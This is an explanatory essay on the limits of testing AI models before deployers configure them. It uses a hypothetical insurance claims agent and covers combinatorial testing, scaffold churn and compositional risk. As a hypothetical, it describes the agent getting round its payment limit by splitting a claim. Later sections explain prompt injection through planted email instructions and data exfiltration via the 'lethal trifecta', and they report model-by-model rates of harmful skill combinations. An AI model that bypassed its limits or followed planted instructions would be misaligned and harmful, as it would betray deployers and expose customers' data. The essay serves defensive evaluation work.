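# The limits of evaluating AI models before deployers configure them

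## Models, configurations and who tests them

Evaluating an AI model means setting it tasks under controlled conditions and scoring the results. Developers do this before they release a model, sometimes with help from a government institute or a contractor, and use the results to help decide what to release and with which safeguards. Other organisations then build products on the released model. A bank may connect it to customer accounts, and a software firm may connect it to its code. Each organisation decides what the model may read, what it may change and who checks the work. The testers could not know these choices because the organisations had not made them yet. Buyers and regulators may still treat the test results as evidence about the finished products, which the testers did not evaluate.

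### From a model to a deployed system

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Given some text, it produces probabilities for what comes next, and software picks from those probabilities to produce an answer. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains that a model by itself has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. It can output a request to search a database, but another program has to run the search.

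That program is called the scaffold. It sends the model a task, instructions and a list of tools. A tool is any function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a database query or a payment. If the model's output is a tool request, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit. A model running in such a loop is called an agent.

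Many engineers call the scaffold a harness. Hugging Face distinguishes the two, using "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from and "harness" for the code that makes the calls, but it acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. Here the two words mean the same thing. An evaluation harness, by contrast, is the test equipment that hands out tasks, records what happens and grades it. Anthropic makes this distinction in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and its harness together.

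A deployed system is the whole product in use, including its data, its users and any human supervision. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The same weakness looks different at each stage. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore's AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes how a tendency to make things up may lead a general-purpose model to invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot to invent a refund policy, and an agent to pay out the wrong refund.

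Every model evaluation tests a model in some setup, usually a sparse one that the tester picked. Even a multiple-choice benchmark needs a prompt and a rule for turning the model's probabilities into an answer.

### A claims agent and its configuration

Suppose an insurer builds an agent to handle household claims. A customer emails about a burst pipe and attaches a plumber's invoice. The email starts the agent, which looks up the customer's policy and past claims and passes the invoice to a second agent that checks documents. If everything seems in order, the claims agent pays claims of up to £1,000 without asking anyone. Larger claims go to a human handler.

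The insurer is invented, but the design is common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agent products as of the end of 2025. Thirteen were platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows. On six of the 30, the finished agent can start from an event such as a new email and run with no human involved. Anthropic's guide also illustrates agent testing with a support agent that must verify a customer's identity and then process a refund of no more than 100.

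The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that sets up a model for its own use or for its customers. The configuration is everything the deployer chooses around the model, including the scaffold, the instructions and the budget. The scaffold determines how much of a long correspondence stays in the model's context and what happens after a failed database query. In the instructions, the deployer might ask the model to settle simple claims quickly or to refer anything odd to a handler, and a difference of a few words may change many decisions. The budget limits the steps, computing time and reasoning the model can use on a claim.

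Other choices concern what the agent can reach. The claims agent has tools for reading email, searching records and making payments. The insurer need not have written any of them, because 20 of the 30 products in the index support the Model Context Protocol, a common interface through which AI applications connect to tools built by others. Data access is a separate choice, since the same search tool may return one customer's file or every customer's. Permissions are also separate, since the same payment tool can have a limit of £50 or £1,000. Finally, delegation means that the claims agent hands part of the task to the document checker, possibly along with some of its own permissions.

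Even the model within a product can vary. Nine of the 30 products let the user choose among models from different providers. A model's name also does not fully determine what runs, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Different hosting companies may serve the same model with different limits on text length, or with its numbers stored at lower precision, and its abilities can differ materially as a result.

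*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights. S is the prompt, memory, retrieval, interface and tools. C is the context, meaning who the users are, what they ask for and what oversight exists. A configuration covers S and the parts of C that a deployer controls, such as permissions. It excludes the rest of C, such as the emails that customers send.

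They argue from the formula by comparing two hospital systems with identical weights. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the reply. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. The two behave differently, but examining M could not reveal the difference, because M is the same in both. So knowing M does not determine B unless S and C are also fixed, or make no difference.

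The argument's logic is hard to fault, but it proves less than the paper's title may suggest. It shows that tests of a model cannot determine deployed behaviour exactly, but the tests could still be informative. If B hardly changed when S and C did, one test in one setup would serve nearly every deployer. How much behaviour changes in practice has to be measured. The hospital example cannot settle this, because Vishwarupe and colleagues built the difference into it.

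### Who tests what, and when

Models are difficult to evaluate upstream because the testing happens before it is known how others will set them up. A developer gathers data, trains the model on it and then refines the model with further training. Upstream evaluators, who include the developer's own testers, government institutes and contractors, test the model around this point. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside testers are meant to "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety-critical capabilities and mitigations. Deployers, often other companies, integrate the model into products after this testing. Bengio and colleagues give the everyday example of a firm that designs a customer-service chatbot around someone else's model. After launch, developers continue to update models and deployers add tools.

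The upstream evaluator therefore has to invent a setup by writing prompts, choosing a scaffold and tools if the tasks call for them, setting the reasoning effort and deciding whether to leave the safeguards on. These choices affect the results. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, count prompt formats, inference settings and execution context as part of what an agent evaluation measures. The international network's guide recommends that test conditions reflect, as far as is practical, the conditions in which people will use the model. This is sensible advice for testing a known product, but it is hard to follow for a new general-purpose model with no known deployer, because the model has thousands of possible uses and the evaluator has no specific one to imitate.

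Each party also sees a different part of the system. The developer knows how it trained the model and can retrain it. An outside evaluator sees as much of the model as the developer allows and controls its own test setup, but cannot change the model or anyone's product. The insurer sees its own instructions, records and daily traffic and can change any of its settings the same day, but it cannot inspect the model. Often there is another company between the developer and the deployer. Staufer and colleagues describe the agent builder of HubSpot, a business-software firm, where customers fill in templates to make their own agents on top of OpenAI's models. The platform cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the model, so neither fully sees what the other contributed. Nobody in the chain has much control over external tools.

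The gap is narrower for some products. OpenAI builds both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent and can see the setting in which it runs, so its testers can examine something close to the finished product. But when the index closed, only four of the 30 products had a system card (a developer's published account of its tests) that covered the agent and not just the underlying model. For 23 of the products, Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing. They worked from public documents, so some of these companies may have run tests without publishing them.

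For the claims agent, the upstream evaluator's position looks like this:

| Fact about the claims agent | What the upstream evaluator could have known |
|---|---|
| The model it runs on | The model itself, in the version under test. Not that an insurer would choose it, nor what later updates would change |
| Incoming email starts it | That deployers often connect email. Not who writes to this mailbox |
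| Its instructions on when to pay | Nothing |
| It searches customer records | That such access is common. Not whether a search returns one file or thousands |
| It pays up to £1,000 | That payment tools exist. Not the limit, nor whether the payment software enforces it or the instructions merely mention it |
| It delegates to a document checker | That deployers combine agents. Not which model the checker uses or which permissions it receives |
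| The mix of honest, mistaken and fraudulent claims | Nothing specific to this insurer |
| A handler takes the larger claims | Nothing |

An imaginative evaluator could have foreseen each type of component here and built a mock insurance office for testing, but it could not have known the particular combination of limit, records and document checker. Tests in the mock office are informative to the extent that its differences from the real one don't matter, which the evaluator cannot check.

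### Four claims an evaluation may support

Test results support claims about either capability, which is what a system can do if pushed, or propensity, which is what it tends to do in given conditions. Both depend on circumstances, and careful definitions of capability reflect this. The glossary in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), for example, defines a model's capabilities as what it can reliably do "given specified inputs and conditions". This leads to four different claims, which a single behaviour can illustrate. Suppose the claims agent gets round its limit by splitting a £3,000 claim into three payments of £1,000.

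An evaluation may support the claim that a model is capable of a particular behaviour. One clear instance in a mock office is enough, because the claim is only that the behaviour appears in at least one configuration. That instance does not establish whether the behaviour would appear in an insurer's own configuration.

The claim that the model cannot do it is far more demanding, because it covers every configuration that someone might plausibly build, including ones with better tools, a larger budget or instructions that encourage the trick. Five hundred test runs without a split payment may mean that the model cannot find the trick, or that the tests gave it no occasion to. The claim matters a great deal for more dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that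 the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

A tester may say instead that the model tends not to split payments. This is a claim about a rate, which depends on both the configuration and the usage distribution, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. An agent that splits one payment in a thousand when the claims are routine may do it far more often when customers are angry and the instructions stress speed. Evaluation practice is least developed for this kind of claim, about a model's propensity. The international network's guide and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) both leave propensity out of scope.

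Last, someone may claim that the insurer's deployment is safe enough. This claim covers one configuration and one stream of customers, and it also depends on facts unrelated to the model. A model with a strong tendency to split payments may do little damage if the bank's software refuses a second payment on the same insurance claim. A model that almost never misbehaves may still be too risky if the agent can also change customers' account details. Someone also has to decide how much loss is acceptable, because no test can determine that, even a test of the deployment itself.

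Evaluators need to know which of these claims still hold when the configuration changes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) asks whether safety results hold when the conditions that produced them change. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares scaffolds on one capability benchmark, calls scores from a single scaffold "scaffold-conditional point estimates, not model properties". Read strictly, that would limit every upstream result to the setup that produced it, and an insurer could learn almost nothing from tests done before its agent existed. It is also clearly wrong to treat one score as a fact about every product built on the model. An evaluator could avoid both errors by testing every configuration that matters, if there were few enough to list.

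## Why the possible configurations cannot all be tested

An evaluator cannot test every configuration, for two reasons. Even a fixed set of tools, data and software can be combined in too many ways. The set is also not fixed, because deployers use components that the evaluator never saw or that did not exist when it ran its tests. Software testers have a good method for handling large numbers of combinations, and part of it also works for AI agents, but it does not cover components missing from the evaluator's set.

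### Counting the combinations

Suppose the insurer can connect its claims agent to any of twenty optional tools, such as email, records search, payments and a weather service. Each tool is either connected or not, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets of tools. If the insurer also chooses among three levels of data access, four delegation patterns and five system prompts (the standing instructions that the scaffold sends with every task), the total is multiplied by 3 × 4 × 5 = 60, giving 62,914,560 configurations. The same agent can handle the same claim differently from one run to the next, so an evaluator would want about five runs of each configuration, or roughly 315 million runs.

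Each of those runs covers one claim. At ten pence each, the runs would cost about £31 million, and repeating them with a hundred different claims would cost £3.1 billion. Five more optional tools would multiply either total by 32.

Real products can have far more settings. In *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), Baltes and Treude counted 185 settings keys in the October 2026 documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If each key were an independent on/off switch, there would be 2^185 combinations, a number with 56 digits. That figure exaggerates the problem, because some settings depend on others and many combinations would never be built. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a comparison of publicly available scaffolds, found that the same design choices tend to appear together. But even if 99% of the claims agent's configurations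 were implausible, about 629,000 would remain.

CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of an AI safety textbook, concludes from this kind of growth that comprehensive testing is "fundamentally intractable". It asks how testers who can explore only 0.001% of possible interactions could be confident they have found the most dangerous ones. The percentage is illustrative and the question is fair, but the fraction of combinations tested is a poor measure of how much the tests can reveal.

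### Covering every pair with eight tests

Software testers address this problem with combinatorial interaction testing, which relies on the fact that a fault usually depends on only a few settings. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven whose controller fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes. Any test with those two settings will expose the fault, regardless of the other settings. A tester can therefore skip most combinations, as long as every pair of settings appears in at least one test.

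The tool for arranging this is a covering array. Each row of the array is a test and each column is a factor, meaning something the tester can vary. In an array of strength t, every combination of values for any t factors appears in at least one row. Here is an array of strength 2 for three of the claims agent's tools:

| Test | Email | Records search | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on |
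| 2 | on | off | off |
| 3 | off | on | off |
| 4 | off | off | on |

Any two columns contain all four possibilities (both on, both off, and each on without the other). Four tests therefore cover every pair, whereas testing every combination would take eight. The saving grows very quickly with the number of tools. In the early 1970s, Katona, and independently Kleitman and Spencer, worked out the maximum number of on/off factors for which N tests can cover all pairs. It is the number of ways to choose N/2 things, rounded up, from N − 1. With seven tests the limit is 15 factors (the ways to choose four things from six). With eight it is 35 (four from seven). Twenty tools therefore need eight tests.

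*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Kleitman and Spencer's way of building such an array. For twenty tools, the tester runs eight tests. Every tool is on in the first test, and each tool is on in exactly three of the other seven, with no two tools on in the same three. Any two tools are therefore both on in the first test. Because their sets of three tests differ, each tool is also on at least once while the other is off. The two sets together take up at most six of the seven tests, so both tools are off in at least one.

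Those eight configurations are less than 0.001% of the 1,048,576 possible sets of tools, yet they cover all four on/off combinations for each of the 190 pairs of tools, 760 combinations in total.

The claims agent's other settings raise the number of tests somewhat. Each of the five system prompts has to appear with each of the four delegation patterns, so covering all pairs takes at least 20 tests. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a general bound based on the same reasoning, by which strength 3 takes at least 60 tests and strength 6 at least 480. Actual arrays are usually larger than these minimums, but the claims agent needs thousands of tests at most. Some combinations may also be impossible, for example if the payment tool cannot work without records search. Serra and colleagues point out that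 finding the smallest array then becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. This matters little in practice, because their approximate method often finds the smallest array anyway.

All of this depends on faults involving few factors, and Kuhn and colleagues tested that assumption against records of real failures. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among US recalls of medical devices over 15 years, 109 had enough detail to show what triggered the failure. Testing all pairs would have exposed 97% of those flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Testing all pairs was less effective on the planning software for NASA's Deep Space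 1 probe, where it exposed over 80% of the bugs in some components but only about half of those in the engine and the interfaces.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors, warns that testing pairs is not enough, and acknowledges that no such testing guarantees finding every defect. An older summary, NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". The evidence is limited partly because the studies could only count conditions for failures that somebody had noticed and documented well. Of the 342 medical recalls, 233 lacked the necessary detail. A fault that needs seven conditions would occur rarely and be hard to reproduce, so it would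 be less likely to be recorded in enough detail to count.

### How much of this carries over to AI agents

Combinatorial testing needs a closed list of factors with a few values each, a clear pass or fail result, repeatable outcomes, and faults that each involve only a few factors. Agents don't fully meet any of these conditions, but some of these gaps are much easier to fix than others.

The assumption of repeatability does not hold at all. A microwave controller with a fault at "High" and 20 minutes fails every time those settings are combined, so testing the pair once is enough. But if a pair of tools causes the claims agent to make a wrong payment in one run out of a hundred, five runs will all look fine about 95% of the time. An evaluator can rerun each row of the array, which adds many runs, but the total is still far below 315 million.

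Tests of the claims agent partly meet the need for a clear pass or fail. NIST's *Our Research Program* notes that software testing normally requires an expected output for every test. A program can check whether a payment exceeded £1,000 or went to the wrong account, but it takes judgement to decide whether a refusal was fair or whether three payments on one claim were legitimate. Evaluators often give such decisions to another language model, which also makes mistakes. *STELLAR* (2026), a study of automated testing for language-model applications, compared a model's pass/fail verdicts with human labels. The model's F1 score, which would be 1 if it missed no failures and raised no false alarms, was 0.79 on safety questions and 0.71 on a navigation assistant. Over thousands of tests, errors at that rate would leave a tester with many false alarms to investigate and some real failures marked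 as passes.

It is less clear whether agents' faults involve few factors. The most direct evidence comes from *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026), which tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On a question-answering benchmark with a small open model, a formula that added up the components' separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation in scores. This result supports combinatorial testing less than it seems to, because a formula can score well on such data by getting one component, tool use, right. Tool use accounted for about 70% of the total effect, partly because configurations without it also lacked the command for submitting an answer.

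The same data contain a possible three-way interaction. With tool use alone, the agent scored 0.284. Adding structured reasoning lowered the score to 0.217, and adding reflection instead lowered it to 0.212. If those losses had added up, using both would have given about 0.145, but the agent scored 0.271. Liu treats this as exploratory because the estimate is very uncertain and the effect nearly disappeared on a mathematics benchmark. With a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the tested configurations scored almost the same, so interactions may matter less for average performance as models improve. These results don't measure rare and harmful failures, which average scores can easily hide.

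Evidence from simpler systems is encouraging. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) applied changes such as blur and brightness to the inputs of image and text classifiers. From tests with one or two changes at a time, they predicted accuracy under three or four changes with an overall error below 7%. They also show that three changes with six levels each make 216 combinations, or 916 if the order of the changes affects the result. Order is more likely to matter for agents, because they act in sequences. An agent that reads an invoice and then looks up the policy may reason differently from one that does the reverse. Kuhn and colleagues warned that combinatorial methods may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events.

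Agents are also harder to test because they may not use the tools they are given. In ordinary software, setting the timer to 20 minutes puts that value into effect, but an agent connected to a payment tool may never pay anyone in a given run. A covering array therefore guarantees that two tools are available together, but not that the agent uses them together. Which tools the model picks may also depend on what else is available, so a pair that causes trouble in an agent with three tools may go unused in a test with twenty.

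The size of real tool collections makes this worse. By one count, 90,200 tools are available through the Model Context Protocol, and they form about 4.07 billion pairs. Under the formula from Katona and from Kleitman and Spencer, 20 tests would cover every pair, but each test would connect about 45,000 tools at once, more than any agent could use sensibly. If a test can hold only twenty tools, it covers 190 pairs, and the evaluator needs at least 21 million tests. Covering arrays need few tests because each test combines many factors, and agents can tolerate only a limited number of them.

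There is little direct evidence on whether covering arrays find more failures in language-model systems than methods that take less effort. *STELLAR* provides only indirect evidence, because it varied users' questions rather than configurations. On safety questions, tests designed to cover combinations of four features found about as many failures as random tests. A search that used earlier results to choose the next test found failures at more than twice the rate of the best alternative. That search looks better for finding problems, but the tester can't say afterwards what it has covered.

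Researchers are nevertheless starting to apply related designs to scaffolds. Baltes and Treude plan to test 16 of the 32 combinations of five features of a coding agent, which will let them estimate every pairwise effect if interactions among three or more features are negligible. Liu's result suggests that they should check that assumption. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses balanced pairs of scaffold components to choose a compact set of scaffolds for training a model. An upstream evaluator who has settled on twenty tools can use a covering array to test every pair in relatively few runs. The results can support a claim that no pair on the list produced a visible failure in these runs, with these tasks, but not a claim about tools that are not on the list.

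### The list of ingredients is open

Combinatorial testing, as Qin and colleagues define it, starts from a finite set of parameters, each with a finite set of values. Some of the insurer's choices fit this definition well enough. The payment limit could be £50 or £1,000, and the tester can pick a few amounts in between. Testers routinely handle wide ranges this way, dividing them into classes whose members should all behave alike.

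System prompts are hard to treat this way. The five in the count are only five of an unlimited number of possible texts, and it is hard to say which others each one represents. Liu rewrote the instructions for the five components in three styles with the same meaning. The rankings of six configurations agreed only weakly between styles, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.49, where 1 would mean an identical order. In all three styles, however, tool use alone beat the full set of components. So an evaluator may be able to generalise about components across wordings, but not about the finer differences between configurations.

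Tools can also appear after the evaluation. Suppose the insurer connects its agent to a new service that estimates repair costs from photographs. Nobody could have tested the agent with this service before it existed, and the upstream evaluator may never hear about it. If the evaluator did know about this twenty-first tool, adding it to the covering array would be easy, because eight tests can cover up to 35 tools. The tester would switch the tool on in four of the eight configurations and rerun those four. A company can also change what its external tool does without renaming it, in which case the old tests covered a different tool.

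Some agents don't have a fixed set of tools even on the day they run. A scaffold may let users add connections for one session, or let the model search a catalogue and pick tools that seem useful. An agent with permission to run code can write a script to replace a missing tool. The evaluator's table would list that permission as a single setting, but it covers any program the model can write. Other systems also change the scaffold. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a paper on automating scaffold design, describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly modifies and evaluates agent code, and Hyperagents, which also make the improvement procedure editable. An evaluator could test the scaffold such a system starts with, and perhaps some of the scaffolds it produces, but could not list the latter beforehand.

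A configuration also includes private data. The claims agent can search decades of customer records that the insurer has no reason to share with a model developer. Years ago, a handler might have written "promised to pay, settle without further checks" in a customer's file, referring to one claim. The agent could read that note while handling a new claim from the same customer and pay at once. An evaluator could have tested records search together with payments and missed this failure, because it depends on a sentence in the insurer's files. Mock records help, but they contain only the oddities the evaluator thought to include.

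Scaffolds also change rapidly, which makes them hard for an evaluator to treat as fixed. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often new versions of five open-source coding scaffolds were released between March 2025 and February 2026. They compared these scaffolds with two established programming tools, the editor VS Code and the command-line program GitHub CLI.

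| Software | Releases per week |
|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 12.4 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.3 |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 10.0 |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 |
| VS Code | 0.8 |
| GitHub CLI | 0.6 |

At OpenCode's rate, a two-week evaluation would span 36 releases. The higher figures probably overstate how much change most users experience. Qwen Code's 288 releases seem to include nightly and other pre-release builds, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues identify only about 43 stable versions, or roughly 1.5 a week. All five scaffolds first appeared between April and November 2025, and software often changes fastest when it is new. Gemini CLI's releases had already slowed by the end of the study. An insurer's scaffold may also change less often than a popular coding tool. But a scaffold with 1.5 stable releases a week would still change repeatedly before any evaluation that takes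 months was finished.

Frequent releases matter because they can change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on the same 50 programming tasks with the same model. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward or downward trend, and some of that spread is chance. The change in token use was clearer. The number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) rose from about 391,000 per task in the earliest releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. One release used 52% more tokens than the version published a day earlier while solving the same share of tasks. The code changes that caused this increase had passed all of the project's automated checks, which tested whether the software ran correctly, not how the agent behaved.

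Many people who use these scaffolds would not know that anything had changed. Ben Sghaier and colleagues report that most coding agents of this kind either update themselves or press users to upgrade. Researchers also keep poor track of versions. Baltes and Treude examined 325 published experiments with coding agents and found that only 15 came with the exact version of every scaffold used. Anyone comparing the other 310 with a current product could not tell from the papers exactly which software had produced the results.

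A deployer can stop this source of change by keeping the scaffold at one version, but it will miss later repairs, including security repairs. The insurer could then test its own agent on software that does not change. An upstream evaluator can keep to one version in its own laboratory, but it does not control which version the insurer runs.

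## How tools and data combine into new risks

An evaluator could test every component of the claims agent, in the exact version the insurer runs, and find nothing wrong. The agent could still be unsafe, because some failures occur only when several components are used together. For example, the agent could leak customers' private details even though its email reader, records search and messaging tool each work as intended.

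### Three abilities that together allow disclosure

The claims agent reads email from anyone who writes to the insurer, searches customer records and sends messages to people outside the company. An insurer could hardly automate its claims without all three. But the scaffold joins the insurer's instructions, the incoming email and the search results into one sequence, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts come from someone it should obey. A stranger can therefore put instructions in an email, and the model may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Because the agent can also search records and send messages, it may then send the stranger a customer's details.

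In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) stated the general conditions for this kind of theft. The agent must have access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider controls and can use to instruct the model, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three would close off this route.

The condition depends on the agent's abilities, and one tool may supply several of them. A mailbox of old correspondence, for example, contains both private data and text from strangers. Ways of sending information out are easy to overlook, because almost any tool that makes a web request provides one. If the insurer stopped its agent from sending email, the agent might still send text, attached to a photograph, to the outside service that estimates repair costs.

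Avoiding the three-part combination does not make an agent safe in general. An agent with access to email and payments but no private records has little to disclose, but a fraudster may still persuade it to pay. Accidental leaks require only two of the three abilities. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. Each tool passes its own permission check, and the leak can happen without an attacker.

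Willison lists more than a dozen products from large companies where researchers found the three-part flaw, and was still collecting new cases and commentary in 2026. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the channel that could send data out. A vendor can do this for a product whose parts it chose, but not for a customer who connects tools from different makers. An upstream evaluator has the same difficulty. It can measure how often a model obeys instructions planted in an email, but it does not know whether the finished agent will have anything to disclose.

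Few tools have all three abilities by themselves. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. They confirmed that 1,062 of the tools had at least one of the abilities: 487 could bring in outside content, 406 could reach private data and 190 could send information out. Only two tools and two servers had all three. These counts are probably low, since about 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers could not easily obtain.

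The person who connects the tools nearly always creates the combination. A reviewer who examined the 12,230 tools one at a time would find only two that meet the whole condition, but there are more than 37 million ways to pick one tool of each kind. The supply of tools has also grown since then. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a study by Stein that tracked 177,436 tools between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, the share of tools that can change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65%.

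### Computing what an agent can reach

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) offers deployers a systematic alternative to looking for dangerous combinations by intuition. It represents each capability as a node in a diagram called a directed hypergraph. A rule links a set of preconditions to a set of results, and it fires only when all its preconditions are present. Unlike an arrow in an ordinary graph, which runs from one node to one other, a single rule can start from several nodes.

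The claims agent starts with three capabilities: it reads outside email (E), searches customer records (R) and sends messages (M). Three rules describe what follows from them:

1. {E} → {I}: if the agent reads outside email, outsiders can instruct the model (I).
2. {R} → {P}: if it searches customer records, private details reach the model (P).
3. {I, P, M} → {D}: if outsiders can instruct the model, private details reach it and it can send messages, then disclosure is possible (D).

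The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything reachable from A. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains A and that no rule can extend. To compute it, start with A, fire every rule whose preconditions are all present, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. For A = {E, R, M} the calculation takes three rounds:

| Round | Capabilities at the start | Rules that add something | Added |
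|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E, R, M | 1 and 2 | I, P |
| 2 | E, R, M, I, P | 3 | D |
| 3 | E, R, M, I, P, D | none | nothing |

So cl({E, R, M}) = {E, R, M, I, P, D}, which includes disclosure. Spera's own example is a travel agent that starts with two capabilities, understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile. After five rounds it has all twelve capabilities in the diagram, including the ability to offer a discounted package.

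If the insurer removes any one of the three starting capabilities, disclosure disappears from the closure:

- cl({E, R}) = {E, R, I, P}
- cl({E, M}) = {E, M, I}
- cl({R, M}) = {R, M, P}

Three tools can be unsafe together even when every pair of them is safe, so testing every pair is not enough. This can happen without an attacker. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes three tools, each permitted to run in two of a company's three network zones. Any two of the tools share a zone, but no zone permits all three.

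Spera's central theorem, which generalises the example, is that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

*Proof.* Take three capabilities, u, v and f, of which only f is forbidden, and a single rule, {u, v} → {f}. The rule cannot fire from u alone, so cl({u}) = {u}, which is safe. It cannot fire from v alone either, so cl({v}) = {v} is also safe. But cl({u, v}) = {u, v, f}, which contains f. The union is therefore unsafe. ∎

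The proof depends on at least one rule having more than one precondition. If every rule had only one, each capability reachable from the union of A and B would trace back to a single starting capability in A or B. Any forbidden capability would then be reachable from A or B alone, so checking components separately would be enough. Whether it is enough for real agents depends on whether harmful outcomes require several capabilities at once, as disclosure does.

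### How much the theorem proves

Spera concludes that any architecture relying only on component-level guarantees is "structurally incomplete". The theorem supports the narrower claim that component checks cannot guarantee a safe whole when joint preconditions exist. But it is an existence result, so it doesn't show how many real combinations are dangerous.

The mathematics is not new either, as the paper acknowledges. Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and traces the underlying fact to work on logic programming from 1976. Security researchers have also studied for decades how someone can combine permissions to gain more access than intended. A follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), relates the framework to Datalog, an older logic language. Spera's contribution is applying these ideas to AI agents. A provisional patent covers the paper's methods, and this commercial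 interest is a reason for caution about the claimed practical importance, but not about the proof, which readers can quickly check themselves.

The three-node example contradicts another of the paper's theorems, which states that an extra capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Adding v to an empty set yields one new capability, while adding v to {u} yields two, v and f. The union theorem does not depend on this mistake.

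Spera analysed 900 benchmark trajectories, or records of the steps in multi-tool tasks, to find out how common joint preconditions are. Of these, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several earlier results together. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench, a collection of tasks using web services, and 36.5% in TaskBench, which breaks tasks down into linked steps. Most of these dependencies are presumably harmless, as when a travel agent needs both flight and hotel results to work out the best price. The figure therefore supports the assumption that joint preconditions are common in agents' work, but it does not measure danger. It also rests partly on an automated method for spotting dependencies, and Spera had not yet completed a planned replication on two other benchmarks.

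The time needed to compute a closure grows in proportion to the size of the diagram, so even a deployer with thousands of rules could quickly recompute it after adding a tool. Knowing all the rules is harder. If nobody had written down rule 3, the calculation for the claims agent would have stopped at {E, R, M, I, P} and the agent would have looked safe. A closure is an upper limit on what a configuration can reach only if the list of rules is complete.

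No single party is well placed to complete that list. An upstream evaluator could supply rule 1, because the tendency to follow planted instructions comes largely from the model. The insurer knows what its records contain, but perhaps neither knows what the photograph service does with the text it receives.

### Combinations in tests and in published tools

In Spera's model, a rule always fires once its preconditions are present, but a real agent may have everything it needs to cause harm and still not do so. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, measured how often the harm occurs. They tested skills, reusable packages that equip an agent for a type of task. In each of 150 cases, one skill could only find things, such as a device or a setting, and another could act on them. They ran each case five times on each of nine models, in mock environments.

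Agents with only the first skill never produced the harmful outcome, and agents with only the second produced it in 1.4% of runs. Agents with both skills and an ordinary description of the task produced it in 33.6% of runs. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because a run counted as harmful only if the second skill acted on what the first had found, and an agent with one skill could seldom meet that definition.

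The differences between models tell us more, since all nine had the same pairs of skills:

| Model | Harmful outcomes with both skills |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% |

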